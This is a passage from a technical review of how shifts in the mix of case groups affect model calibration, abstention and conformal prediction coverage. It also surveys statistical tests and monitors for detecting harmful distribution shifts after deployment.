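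Overconfidence on one kind of question can also cancel underconfidence on another when results are pooled. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) tested a model that chooses among given options, using questions from 11 sources in 27 European languages. Its expected calibration error was 0.016 for all answers together, but averaged 0.035 within individual sources. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar, so anyone who used it mainly for one of these would see larger calibration errors than the pooled figure. On parallel questions in 26 languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied about as much as chance alone would produce, so a change in the mix of tasks threatens this model's calibration much more than a change in the mix of languages.

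The groups that matter may be ones that nobody has recorded. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) estimated how likely each answer from the model Qwen3-8B was to be right, and calibrated these estimates topic by topic. Among computer-security answers with estimates of 70–80%, 74.7% were right, close to the average estimate of 76.1%. But only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These percentages are rough, because they appear to come from only 34 answers of the first kind and 53 of the second. If the percentages are taken at face value, an increase in the first kind from 39% of the total to 80% would lower accuracy in this range to about 58%, with no change in the estimates.

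*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 50 questions of each of four types, including spatial puzzles and questions about facts the models could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types, so no mix of them could make it look overconfident on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so its overall result depends on the mix of question types in the test.

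### Abstention

Developers often have a model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, and pass those cases to a person. A changed mix can make the threshold unsafe. If a developer in the running example accepts a 20% chance of error, the model is allowed to answer at 80% confidence. But at the 50/50 mix, 36% of the answers at that confidence are wrong.

Abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which a cue points to the right answer in most cases but the wrong one for some groups. In the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, negation words are such a cue. When the model answered every case, its accuracy was 65% on the worst group and 77% on the second worst. When it answered only the half of the cases on which it was most confident, these figures rose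 to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

Abstaining on low-confidence answers can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy in a small group. To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Abstention removes the answers with margins near zero. For a broad family of symmetric, mostly bell-shaped distributions, they proved that this raises accuracy if the model is right more than half the time and lowers it if the model is right less often than that. In the second case, the distribution is centred below zero, so most of the confident answers that remain are wrong. They reduced the problem by training models to do well on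 their worst group, but this requires group labels during training.

A confidence threshold also affects how many cases from each group the model answers. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that a model abstains equally often in every group at every threshold only if its confidence has the same distribution in all of them. Hard cases usually get lower confidence, so when their share rises, more cases go to people, who may not have time for them.

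*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured the effect of poor confidence estimates in 16 African languages. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, seven models had higher confidence in the right one 82% of the time in English but only 60% in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance. To keep their error rates as low as in English, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, even when the confidence threshold for answering was chosen in hindsight. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence doesn't raise this share.

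The size of the gap between 82% and 60% also depends on the mix of English questions. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared, because confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions. When Grimbly instead compared questions whose English versions were equally difficult, most of the gap remained. But the models still got more of the African-language versions wrong, so the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence estimates, harder questions, or both.

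### Coverage and the total variation bound

In the running example, a large calibration set with the 90/10 mix gives a threshold of about 2.72. This is the value of t for which the two groups' misses add up to 10%:

0.9 × e^(−t) + 0.1 × e^(−t/3) = 0.1.

At this threshold, the prediction sets contain the true label for 93.4% of routine cases and 59.6% of hard ones. Overall coverage is therefore the intended 90% when 90% of cases are routine, but it falls to 76.5% when half are hard.

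There is a simple limit on how much coverage can change. Let p_k be group k's share of the calibration data, q_k its share of the new population, and c_k the coverage within the group. In a composition shift with a fixed threshold, c_k stays the same, so

change in coverage = sum of (q_k − p_k) × c_k.

Some groups gain share and others lose it. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so the total gain equals the total loss. This total is the total variation distance between the two mixes, and it is also half the sum of the absolute differences |q_k − p_k|. Coverage changes most if all of this share moves from the group with the highest coverage to the group with the lowest, or the other way round. Therefore

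size of the change in coverage ≤ total variation distance × (highest c_k − lowest c_k).

In the example, the distance is 0.4 and the spread is 33.8 percentage points. Their product, 13.5 points, equals the fall in coverage from 90% to 76.5%. The change always equals this limit when there are only two groups, but it is often smaller with more groups, because some of the share may move between groups with similar coverage. The same argument works for error rates, with group error rates in place of c_k.

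*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a more general bound. Under any kind of shift, coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of inputs and labels. If routine and hard inputs never look alike, that distance is also 0.4 in the example, so the general bound would allow coverage to fall as low as 50%. In simulations with three normal distributions, *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also found the total variation bound too weak to be of much use. The group bound is tighter because it includes the spread in coverage, but estimating that spread requires labelled cases from every group.

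Another approach is to compare the scores directly. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) defines the coverage gap as the difference between the shares of calibration scores and new scores at or below the threshold. In the running example, this difference is at most 15.4 points at any threshold, close to the 13.5 points at the threshold of 2.72. Computing it requires the scores of true labels in the new population, which developers often don't have.

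### Which dataset has the wrong mix

The effect of excess hard cases depends on which dataset or population has them. In each row of this table, one of the three is half hard cases and the other two have the 90/10 mix.

| Where the excess is | Threshold | Coverage on the test set | Coverage in deployment | What to weight towards the deployment population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 2.72 | 76.5% | 90% | Test set |
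| Calibration set | 4.94 | 97.4% | 97.4% | Calibration set |
| Deployment | 2.72 | 90% | 76.5% | Calibration set and test set |

A test set with too many hard cases makes a sound model look bad. The prediction sets work as intended in deployment, and only the measurement is wrong. The developer should weight the test set to match the deployment population, giving each routine case a weight of 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5) and each hard case a weight of 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5). This brings measured coverage back to 90% and the measured error rate back to 6.6%.

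If the calibration set has the excess, the threshold rises to 4.94 and the prediction sets become too large. Suppose the score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a label. A threshold of 2.72 keeps every label with a probability of at least 6.6%, so a set can contain at most 15 labels. A threshold of 4.94 lowers the minimum probability to 0.7%, which allows up to 139 labels. Coverage of 97.4% is safe, but the user has to consider many unnecessary labels. Applying the same weights of 1.8 and 0.2 to the calibration set brings the threshold back to 2.72.

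When the deployment population itself has become harder, users actually experience under-coverage and a 17% error rate. The developer should then weight the calibration set to match the new population, giving routine cases a weight of 0.56 and hard cases a weight of 5. This raises the threshold to 4.94 and restores 90% coverage on the new mix. Applying the same weights to the test set shows the 17% error rate but doesn't reduce it, because the model's answers stay the same.

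Abstention thresholds show the same asymmetry. Imam chose a threshold on each half of a public test suite to keep errors to 5%, then tried it on the other half. The model's accuracy was 86.0% on one half and 83.2% on the other. The threshold from the easier half allowed 8.9% errors on the harder half. The threshold from the harder half allowed only 2.4% errors on the easier half, but the model answered just 61% of the questions there, when it could have answered 78% within the 5% limit. Each half has only 764 questions, so chance may explain some of this, and Imam does not say whether the halves' mixes differ.

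Developers often split one collection at random into a calibration set and a test set, so both have the same wrong mix. If that collection is half hard, the threshold is 4.94, and coverage is the intended 90% on the test set but 97.4% in deployment. If the collection has the 90/10 mix and deployment is half hard, coverage is again 90% on the test set but only 76.5% in deployment. Agreement between the two held-out sets is therefore not evidence that either matches the target population.

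Disagreement between the calibration and test sets also doesn't show which one to correct. A developer who sees 76.5% coverage on a test set with too many hard cases might reweight the calibration set to match the test set. That would raise the threshold to 4.94 and test coverage to 90%, but it would also make the prediction sets needlessly large for users.

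## Testing whether the mix has changed

To check the group mix, a developer has to compare the held-out data with the target population. This comparison needs no labels. If the group of every case is recorded, the developer only has to count the cases in each group. Otherwise, the developer must look for signs of the groups in the inputs or the model's outputs, which usually takes far more data.

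### Counting recorded groups

Suppose the developer in the running example knows that 10% of the target population is hard and has a held-out sample of 316 cases. If the mix is right, the sample should contain about 31.6 hard cases, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A binomial test converts the actual count into a p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this far from 31.6 if the true share is 10%. The developer concludes that the mix differs if the p-value is at most 5%, the usual significance level, which happens here at roughly 43 or more hard cases, or 21 or fewer. As *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) explains, a valid p-value keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the significance level.

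The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For a known share p₀ and a true share p₁ in the sampled data, 80% power at the 5% level requires about

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.15, this is (0.588 + 0.300)² / 0.0025, or 316 cases. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

| Hard share in the held-out data | Error rate there (6.6% in the target population) | Cases needed |
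|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7.1% | 1,856 |
| 15% | 7.9% | 316 |
| 20% | 9.2% | 86 |

If half of the held-out data were hard, ten cases would be enough. These figures assume the developer knows the target share exactly. If the developer has to estimate it from a second sample, distinguishing a 10% share from a 15% share takes about 686 cases in each sample.

With more than two groups, the developer can use the chi-squared test instead. The developer squares the difference between each group's observed and expected counts, divides the square by the expected count, and adds up the results. With 47 hard cases and 269 routine ones, the sum is 15.4² / 31.6 + 15.4² / 284.4, or 8.3. The p-value, here 0.004, comes from the chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one.

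### Why outlier detectors miss a composition shift

An outlier detector cannot replace recorded groups for detecting a composition shift, because it examines one case at a time and flags only those that look unlike the held-out data. After a composition shift, the hard cases in deployment still resemble hard cases in the held-out data, and only how common they are has changed.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits and ODIN, a detector that relies on a classifier's confidence. They set ODIN to accept 95% of ordinary digits. When the original data contained no fives, ODIN flagged 80% of the fives in the new data. When the original data contained all ten digits and the new data contained only fives, it flagged 4% of them, close to the 5% of ordinary digits it flagged by mistake.

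Two-sample tests compare whole samples instead. Their null hypothesis is that the held-out and target cases come from the same distribution. The four tests below differ mainly in which features of a case they use.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on model outputs

This method uses the probabilities that the model already computes, one per class for every case.

1. For one class, find the share of held-out cases whose probability is at or below some value z, and the same share among the target cases.
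2. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any z.
3. The p-value comes from the Kolmogorov distribution, which describes how large this gap gets by chance.
4. Repeat for every class. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so the Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. With ten classes, the developer needs a p-value of 0.5% or less in at least one of them.

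The test takes little compute, but a small change in the mix barely affects the statistic. In a composition shift between two groups, the gap at any z equals the change in the hard share times the gap between the two groups' own distributions at z. A change from 10% to 15% produces a gap of at most 5 points, even if the model's outputs separate the groups perfectly. For a single class and m cases in each sample, the test rejects when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/m), which falls to 5 points at nearly 1,500 cases per sample. If an output separates the groups only as well as the running example's scores do, the true gap is 1.9 points, and each sample needs about 10,000 cases. The Bonferroni correction raises the required sample sizes further. If a group's outputs have the same distribution as everyone else's, the test can't detect a change in that group's share at any sample size.

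### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, usually works on a list of numbers describing each case, such as the features that a neural network computes from an image. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. With a common kernel, the score is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The median distance in the data sets how quickly the score falls.

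The statistic is the average similarity between pairs of held-out cases, plus the average between pairs of target cases, minus twice the average between pairs with one case from each sample. If both samples come from the same distribution, it should be near zero.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The developer pools the cases, splits them at random into two new samples, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If b of the 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the original samples did, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000. When one patient contributes several images, the random splits must keep them in the same sample, or the test will raise too many false alarms.

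In principle, MMD can detect almost any kind of difference, but the statistic shrinks with the square of the change in the mix. If the share of hard cases changes by five percentage points, the statistic is only 0.05², or 1/400, of its value between a purely routine sample and a purely hard one. The number of pairs to compare also grows with the square of the sample size, and power tends to fall as the number of features rises. Applying MMD to the model's outputs avoids some of these problems. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* did this for a model that takes hospital records as input.

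### The classifier two-sample test

Here the developer trains a new classifier to tell held-out cases from target cases.

1. Take equal numbers of cases from both sources and label each case with its source.
2. Train the classifier on half of the cases.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the expected accuracy is 50%.
4. Use a binomial test to find the probability of an accuracy this far from 50% by chance.

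*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance between the distributions. In the running example, a change from 10% to 15% hard cases gives a distance of 0.05, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. Telling 52.5% from 50% with 80% power takes about 3,140 test cases, in addition to those used for training. If half of the held-out data were hard, the best accuracy would be 70%, and about 50 test cases would be enough.

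The main drawback is that this method needs training data from the target population and a new classifier for every comparison. But the developer can also use the classifier to find the cases that look most typical of one source, inspect them, and perhaps identify the group that has grown. The classifier can also supply weights.

### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start with a model that predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients for months and then, one January, in 5%. Since the model is the same, the patients must have changed. Their method, black-box shift detection, compares the model's predictions on two samples, using a chi-squared test on the predicted classes or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probabilities. These tests are standard, and the paper adds a theorem about what a difference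 in the predictions means.

The theorem assumes label shift, so that cases with a given label look the same in both populations, and the model gives each prediction to them equally often. The frequency of a prediction is then

sum over labels of (share of the label × probability of that prediction given the label).

The probabilities in this formula make up the model's confusion matrix. The matrix is invertible when no two label mixes produce the same mix of predictions. If it is invertible and the held-out data contain every label in the target population, then the predictions have the same distribution in both populations if and only if the labels do.

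For example, suppose a model detects 80% of patients with a disease and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. It gives a positive result for 12.5% of patients when 10% have the disease, and for 16.25% when 15% have it. The five-point change in the disease shrinks to 3.75 points in the predictions, and detecting it takes about 654 cases instead of the 316 needed with true diagnoses. The change shrinks less with a more accurate model. In experiments with handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives and found that the test's power rose as they trained the model for longer.

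Without label shift, the theorem still guarantees that the inputs differ if the predictions do, but the inputs can also differ when the predictions are identical. This matters when the groups are not the labels. In the running example, a model could predict each class as often for hard cases as for routine ones, and the share of each predicted class would then be the same at any mix. The full predicted probabilities would often still change with the mix, because models tend to be less confident on hard cases.

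### Early comparisons on images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the target images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of class 0, and recorded how often each test detected the change at the 5% level.

| Test | 200 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
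| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on output probabilities | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 0.45 | 0.61 | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, removal of class 0 only | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Tests on the output probabilities, which any classifier produces, did best overall. But in the last row, the only one where just the mix changed, these tests detected almost nothing with 200 images.

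The dilution described above accounts for much of this. Class 0 makes up about a tenth of each dataset, and the researchers removed 10%, 50% or all of it, which lowers its share to about 9%, 5% or zero. With ten classes and 10,000 images in each sample, the corrected test needs a gap of about 2.4 percentage points to detect a shift. It should therefore detect the two larger removals and miss the smallest, giving a detection rate of about two thirds, close to the 0.70 they observed.

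In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) moved to a more realistic setting with 130,486 retinal images from several hospitals in California. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness in people with diabetes. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral whom it detected, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The lowest figure is imprecise because that group had only 261 test images, but gaps of this size are a good reason to monitor the mix of groups.

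The researchers then simulated target populations made up entirely of one subgroup. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the classifier two-sample test detected a change to lower-quality images, or to patients with other diseases, every time. A change to only Latin American patients was harder to detect because they already made up about 69% of the data. The classifier test needed 2,000 training images to detect it, and neither MMD nor the test on model outputs detected it.

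A shift in patient sex was even harder to detect. The classifier test detected an all-female population at a rate of 0.79, but only with 30,000 training images, and the other tests failed. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, so the traces are faint. If the hospital records sex, however, the shift can be detected from the records instead. Women contributed 60% of the original images, and ten patients chosen independently from a population that is 60% women would all be women only 0.6% of the time, so ten all-female records would be strong evidence of a shift.

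The classifier test did best here, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on outputs did best. The difference is probably due in part to the amount of training data, since the classifier test is weak with small samples. It is also due to the kind of shift, since a test on the outputs of a retinopathy model can detect only changes that affect the grades it assigns.

### More recent tests

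*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on a model's outputs with tests on image features. When disease prevalence changed, tests on outputs worked better. When the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients changed, tests on outputs detected fewer than 5% of the shifts, no better than the false-alarm rate. With 250 mammography exams, tests on outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests on features from any trained network detected at least 80%.

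They therefore ran both kinds of test and applied one Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. If the combined test found a shift, they estimated the new disease frequency from the model's outputs, resampled the held-out data to match it, and compared image features again. They attributed the difference to label shift if it disappeared, and concluded that something else about the images had changed if it remained.

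The gap between features and outputs has since appeared in other models. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested two chest X-ray models with 30 image changes, such as blur and altered brightness. With 200 images per sample, MMD detected a shift in 97% of cases when applied to internal features and in 52% when applied to outputs. These changes affect every image, so the rates do not apply to a change in the mix. The researchers also altered the internal features in six ways that left every output the same. The feature test detected all six changes, while the output test detected none. A feature test can therefore detect a change that has no effect on the model's answers, so detecting a shift does not establish that it is harmful.

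Other tests are designed specifically for subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents one in which the user chooses the smallest subgroup size and the smallest change that matter, and machine-learning methods search for a subgroup that exceeds both. In simulations with ten input features and a shift confined to one subgroup, the test was considerably more powerful than MMD. It was less good at identifying the affected subgroup, with 73.7% accuracy when the outcomes had shifted but only 41.9% when the inputs had.

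*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing the inputs together with a record of whether each prediction was correct. The test needs some labels from deployment, but it can reveal a change in performance within a subpopulation. The paper describes gradual shifts within patient subgroups as an open problem when data are limited, and suggests choosing the most informative cases to label.

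Lu and colleagues applied the classifier test to road-test data from self-driving cars, keeping the driving software fixed. The classifier distinguished data from different weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and data from different regions in the same week with 66.5%. By the formula above, the total variation distances are at least about 0.07 and 0.33. When they looked more closely at the weekly differences, they found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks.

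Two simulations showed why a p-value is a poor measure of the size of a shift. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1% in one and 64.9% in the other, but the p-value was 0.012 both times, because the number of random splits in a permutation test sets a lower limit on it. The accuracy is more informative, but it also varies by chance. Even with 20,000 test cases, it can easily be 0.7 percentage points above or below 50% when nothing has changed.

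### What a non-significant result shows

A non-significant result is stronger evidence that the mix has not changed when the test has more power. Suppose a developer initially thinks the mix is as likely to have changed as not. If the test has 80% power against the change in question, a non-significant result lowers the probability of a change from 50% to about 17%. If the power is 7%, the same as the detection rate for removed class-0 images at 200 samples, the probability falls only to 49.5%.

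Power also varies with the type of change, so a single power figure for a test can be misleading. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026), an astronomy paper, calculates power separately for four two-sample tests and three types of discrepancy. A developer could do something similar by resampling the held-out data to contain, say, 15% hard-looking cases and counting how often the test detects the change.

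For recorded groups, a confidence interval is more useful than a yes-or-no test result. If 38 of 316 held-out cases are hard, the p-value is about 0.23, so the test finds no significant difference from 10%. But the 95% confidence interval for the hard share runs from about 9% to 16%, so the error rate on data with such a mix could be anywhere from 6.3% to 8.2%. The result is good evidence against a hard share of 20% but not against 15%, even though the sample was large enough to detect a 15% share with 80% power.

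When group membership isn't recorded, a non-significant result is evidence against only the differences that the test can detect. For example, a test on the outputs of a chest X-ray model can miss a large change in the proportion of women, even if the model is less accurate for women than for men. Tests on unlabelled cases also can't rule out concept shift, in which the same inputs come to have different labels.

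Passing a test that counts groups does not guarantee the right error rate, because keeping the cases that a model failed also raises the error rate within each group.

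## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A significant result on a two-sample test is evidence that the data have changed, but the change may be trivial or even helpful. In the running example, if hard cases rise from 10% to 10.5% of the total, the error rate rises from 6.6% to 6.73%. That increase is too small to justify retraining the model, yet a binomial test on about 28,600 cases has 80% power to detect the shift, and a busy system can collect that many in a day. If hard cases instead fall to 5%, the error rate drops to 5.3%, but about 240 cases are enough to detect the change with the same power. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise criticizes tests on single input features because they ignore model performance.

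A developer with a significant result therefore still has to find out whether performance has fallen enough to matter. If it has, the developer also needs to know whether the cause is a new mix of cases or a change within the groups, because weights can correct only for the mix. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends separate tests for a shift in the data and for a fall in performance, with a tolerance for small falls. The paper also cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

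### Monitoring the error rate as labels arrive

If true labels arrive eventually, a developer can track the error rate itself. Repeating an ordinary test every week until it gives a significant result raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test at the 5% level has its own chance of one. If 52 weekly tests each used only that week's cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Pooling all the cases since deployment makes the tests overlap, which slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it.

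Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated data. They recomputed an ordinary confidence bound as cases arrived, and the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon passed the intended limit of 10%. A Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the 10% among the tests, which makes each test less sensitive. Under one schedule they tried, a test's share shrinks with the square of its position in the sequence, so the 40th test gets only 0.004% and can detect only large changes.

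They propose a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of bounds recomputed as cases arrive. A single guarantee covers the whole series.

1. Choose a tolerance, say 5 percentage points, and an acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm, say 5%. Split the 5% equally between the two bounds below.
2. From the labelled held-out data, compute an upper bound on the original error rate that is correct with 97.5% probability.
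3. After each newly labelled case or batch, compute a lower bound on the error rate in use. With 97.5% probability, none of these lower bounds is ever too high.
4. Raise an alarm the first time the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of that is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with known limits, but it holds for any kind of shift.

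How soon the alarm comes depends heavily on how tight the bounds are. Suppose the developer in the running example has 1,000 held-out cases, and hard cases grow to half of those in deployment, raising the error rate to 17%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how much the losses vary, adds 4.3 points to the original 6.6%. With the tolerance included, the lower bound on the deployment error must exceed 15.9% to raise an alarm. That is so close to 17% that even an ordinary one-off bound would need about 4,400 labelled cases. A bound that accounts for the low variance of rare errors adds only about 1.5 points, which reduces the number of labelled cases needed to about 360. A confidence sequence needs more cases than a one-off bound, but Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that variance-adaptive bounds raised alarms much earlier.

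They also tested whether the method ignores harmless shifts. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, tolerating a rise of up to 10 points in the error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error rate past that limit. Moving and skewing the digits did, although people would find this the mildest of the three distortions. In a test of prediction sets on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently lowered coverage by more than the tolerance of 5 points.

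The procedure tracks the average error rate since deployment began, so if conditions change over time, a long good period can mask a recent bad one. If the running example's mix becomes half hard after 1,000 cases, the average does not pass 11.6% (the original rate plus 5 points) until another 926 cases. A developer can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests detects a harmful shift. This gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms happen on average but no longer keeps the chance of ever having one low. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses another method of this kind and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the shift raises the error rate more.

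Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) collect true labels for a few cases and use a second model to label the rest. They measure the deployed model's error rate against these artificial labels, then correct it using the cases with true labels, where they can calculate how much the error rate differs between the two kinds of label. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, and it becomes more precise as that model improves.

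In one experiment, a monitor tracked a language model's error rate using one true label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. From step 200, the data included questions that a related model had failed. The true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used the true labels alone. In a similar experiment on images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the two methods responded at about 760 and 800. A monitor that used no labels never responded. These are modest gains, and the settings allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which many users would find too high.

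### Disagreement between retrained models

Without labels, a developer can still check whether the training data determine the model's answers on the new cases. If many models fit the training data equally well but disagree on the new cases, there is little reason to trust the deployed model's answers there. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduce a method for this check, called Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*.

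1. Take a small sample of new, unlabelled cases.
2. Train another model of the same type on the original training data, and reward it for disagreeing with the deployed model on the new cases. The reward is so small that disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more training case right.
3. Set aside the new cases on which the two models disagree, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Stop after at most five models. The disagreement rate is the share of new cases on which at least one of them differed from the deployed model.
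4. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with unseen cases from the original population. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new cases is higher than in 95% of these repetitions.

Detectron can detect a shift from few cases. With ten images of tissue from a different hospital, it detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best of seven other methods. With records of ten heart patients from other countries, a variant that measures the models' uncertainty detected the shift 45% of the time, compared with 15% for the best alternatives. With 50 patients, the variant detected it 100% of the time, compared with 98% for the best alternative.

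The deployed models lost accuracy on all three datasets in these experiments, so the results are good evidence that Detectron detects harmful shifts but weak evidence that it ignores harmless ones. Disagreement also shows only that the training data don't determine the answer, and the deployed model's answer may still be right.

The method assumes covariate shift and a type of model flexible enough to disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it can miss harmful shifts if the model is too simple. When the mix of subpopulations shifts toward hard cases, disagreement will increase only if retrained models can change their answers more easily on hard cases than on routine ones. This is plausible if the hard cases are ambiguous or rare in the training data, but not if every model of that type makes the same confident mistake on them.

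*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a later monitor that also uses disagreement but does not need the training data after deployment. Its detection rates varied more from run to run, and its guarantees also hold only under certain assumptions.

### Weighted conformal martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines monitoring with reweighting. It adapts to a mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only when adapting fails. It needs the true label of each new case because it uses the same scores as conformal prediction.

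For each new case, WATCH computes a p-value, which is the share of scores larger than the new case's score. The share is taken over the calibration cases and the new case itself, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When cases become harder, their scores rise and small p-values become more common. In the running example, the average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if hard cases come to make up half of deployment.

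An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on small values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 turns 1 into 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. A bet on large values multiplies it by 0.5 + p. While the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A process with this property is called a martingale. By a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, if an alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% over any length of time. If half of the running example's cases become hard, a gambler who always bets on small values typically reaches 100 after about 90 cases. WATCH spreads the wealth over several bets because the direction of the shift is not known in advance.

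An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for any change in the scores, including an improvement, because it can also grow by betting on large p-values. When WATCH computes a p-value, it weights each calibration case using an estimate of how much more common such inputs have become. If the weights are correct and the distribution of labels for a given input has not changed, the p-values are uniform again and the martingale no longer tends to grow.

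WATCH decides when to adapt with a separate martingale that uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbours. When the martingale's wealth passes a threshold, WATCH begins training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and derives the weights from that classifier. The weights also adjust the model's prediction sets.

An alarm from the main martingale means that the weights did not restore uniform p-values. If the inputs-only martingale has also detected a change, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to correct, such as the arrival of patients much older than any in the calibration data. If it has not, WATCH diagnoses a concept shift, such as a new strain of bacteria that makes an infection more dangerous for children. The diagnosis can be wrong because a concept shift that happens alongside a covariate shift would look like an extreme covariate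 shift, and because the inputs-only martingale may lack the power to detect a subtle change.

In the first versions of their paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed a more general theorem, which turned out to be false. The corrected theorem adds the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. They say the covariate-shift setting in their experiments always meets this condition.

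In one experiment with US medical spending data, the researchers introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The coverage of ordinary prediction intervals rose above the 90% target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm, and it narrowed the intervals while keeping coverage at 90%. In another experiment, the researchers brightened photographs. When just under half of the images were slightly brighter, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. WATCH did raise an alarm when 70% of the images were extremely bright.

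They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift. The columns headed "strict" show methods with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Methods in the other two columns could raise a false alarm about once every 20,000 cases.

| Dataset | WATCH, strict | Podkopaev and Ramdas, strict | WATCH, looser | Podkopaev and Ramdas, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
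| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

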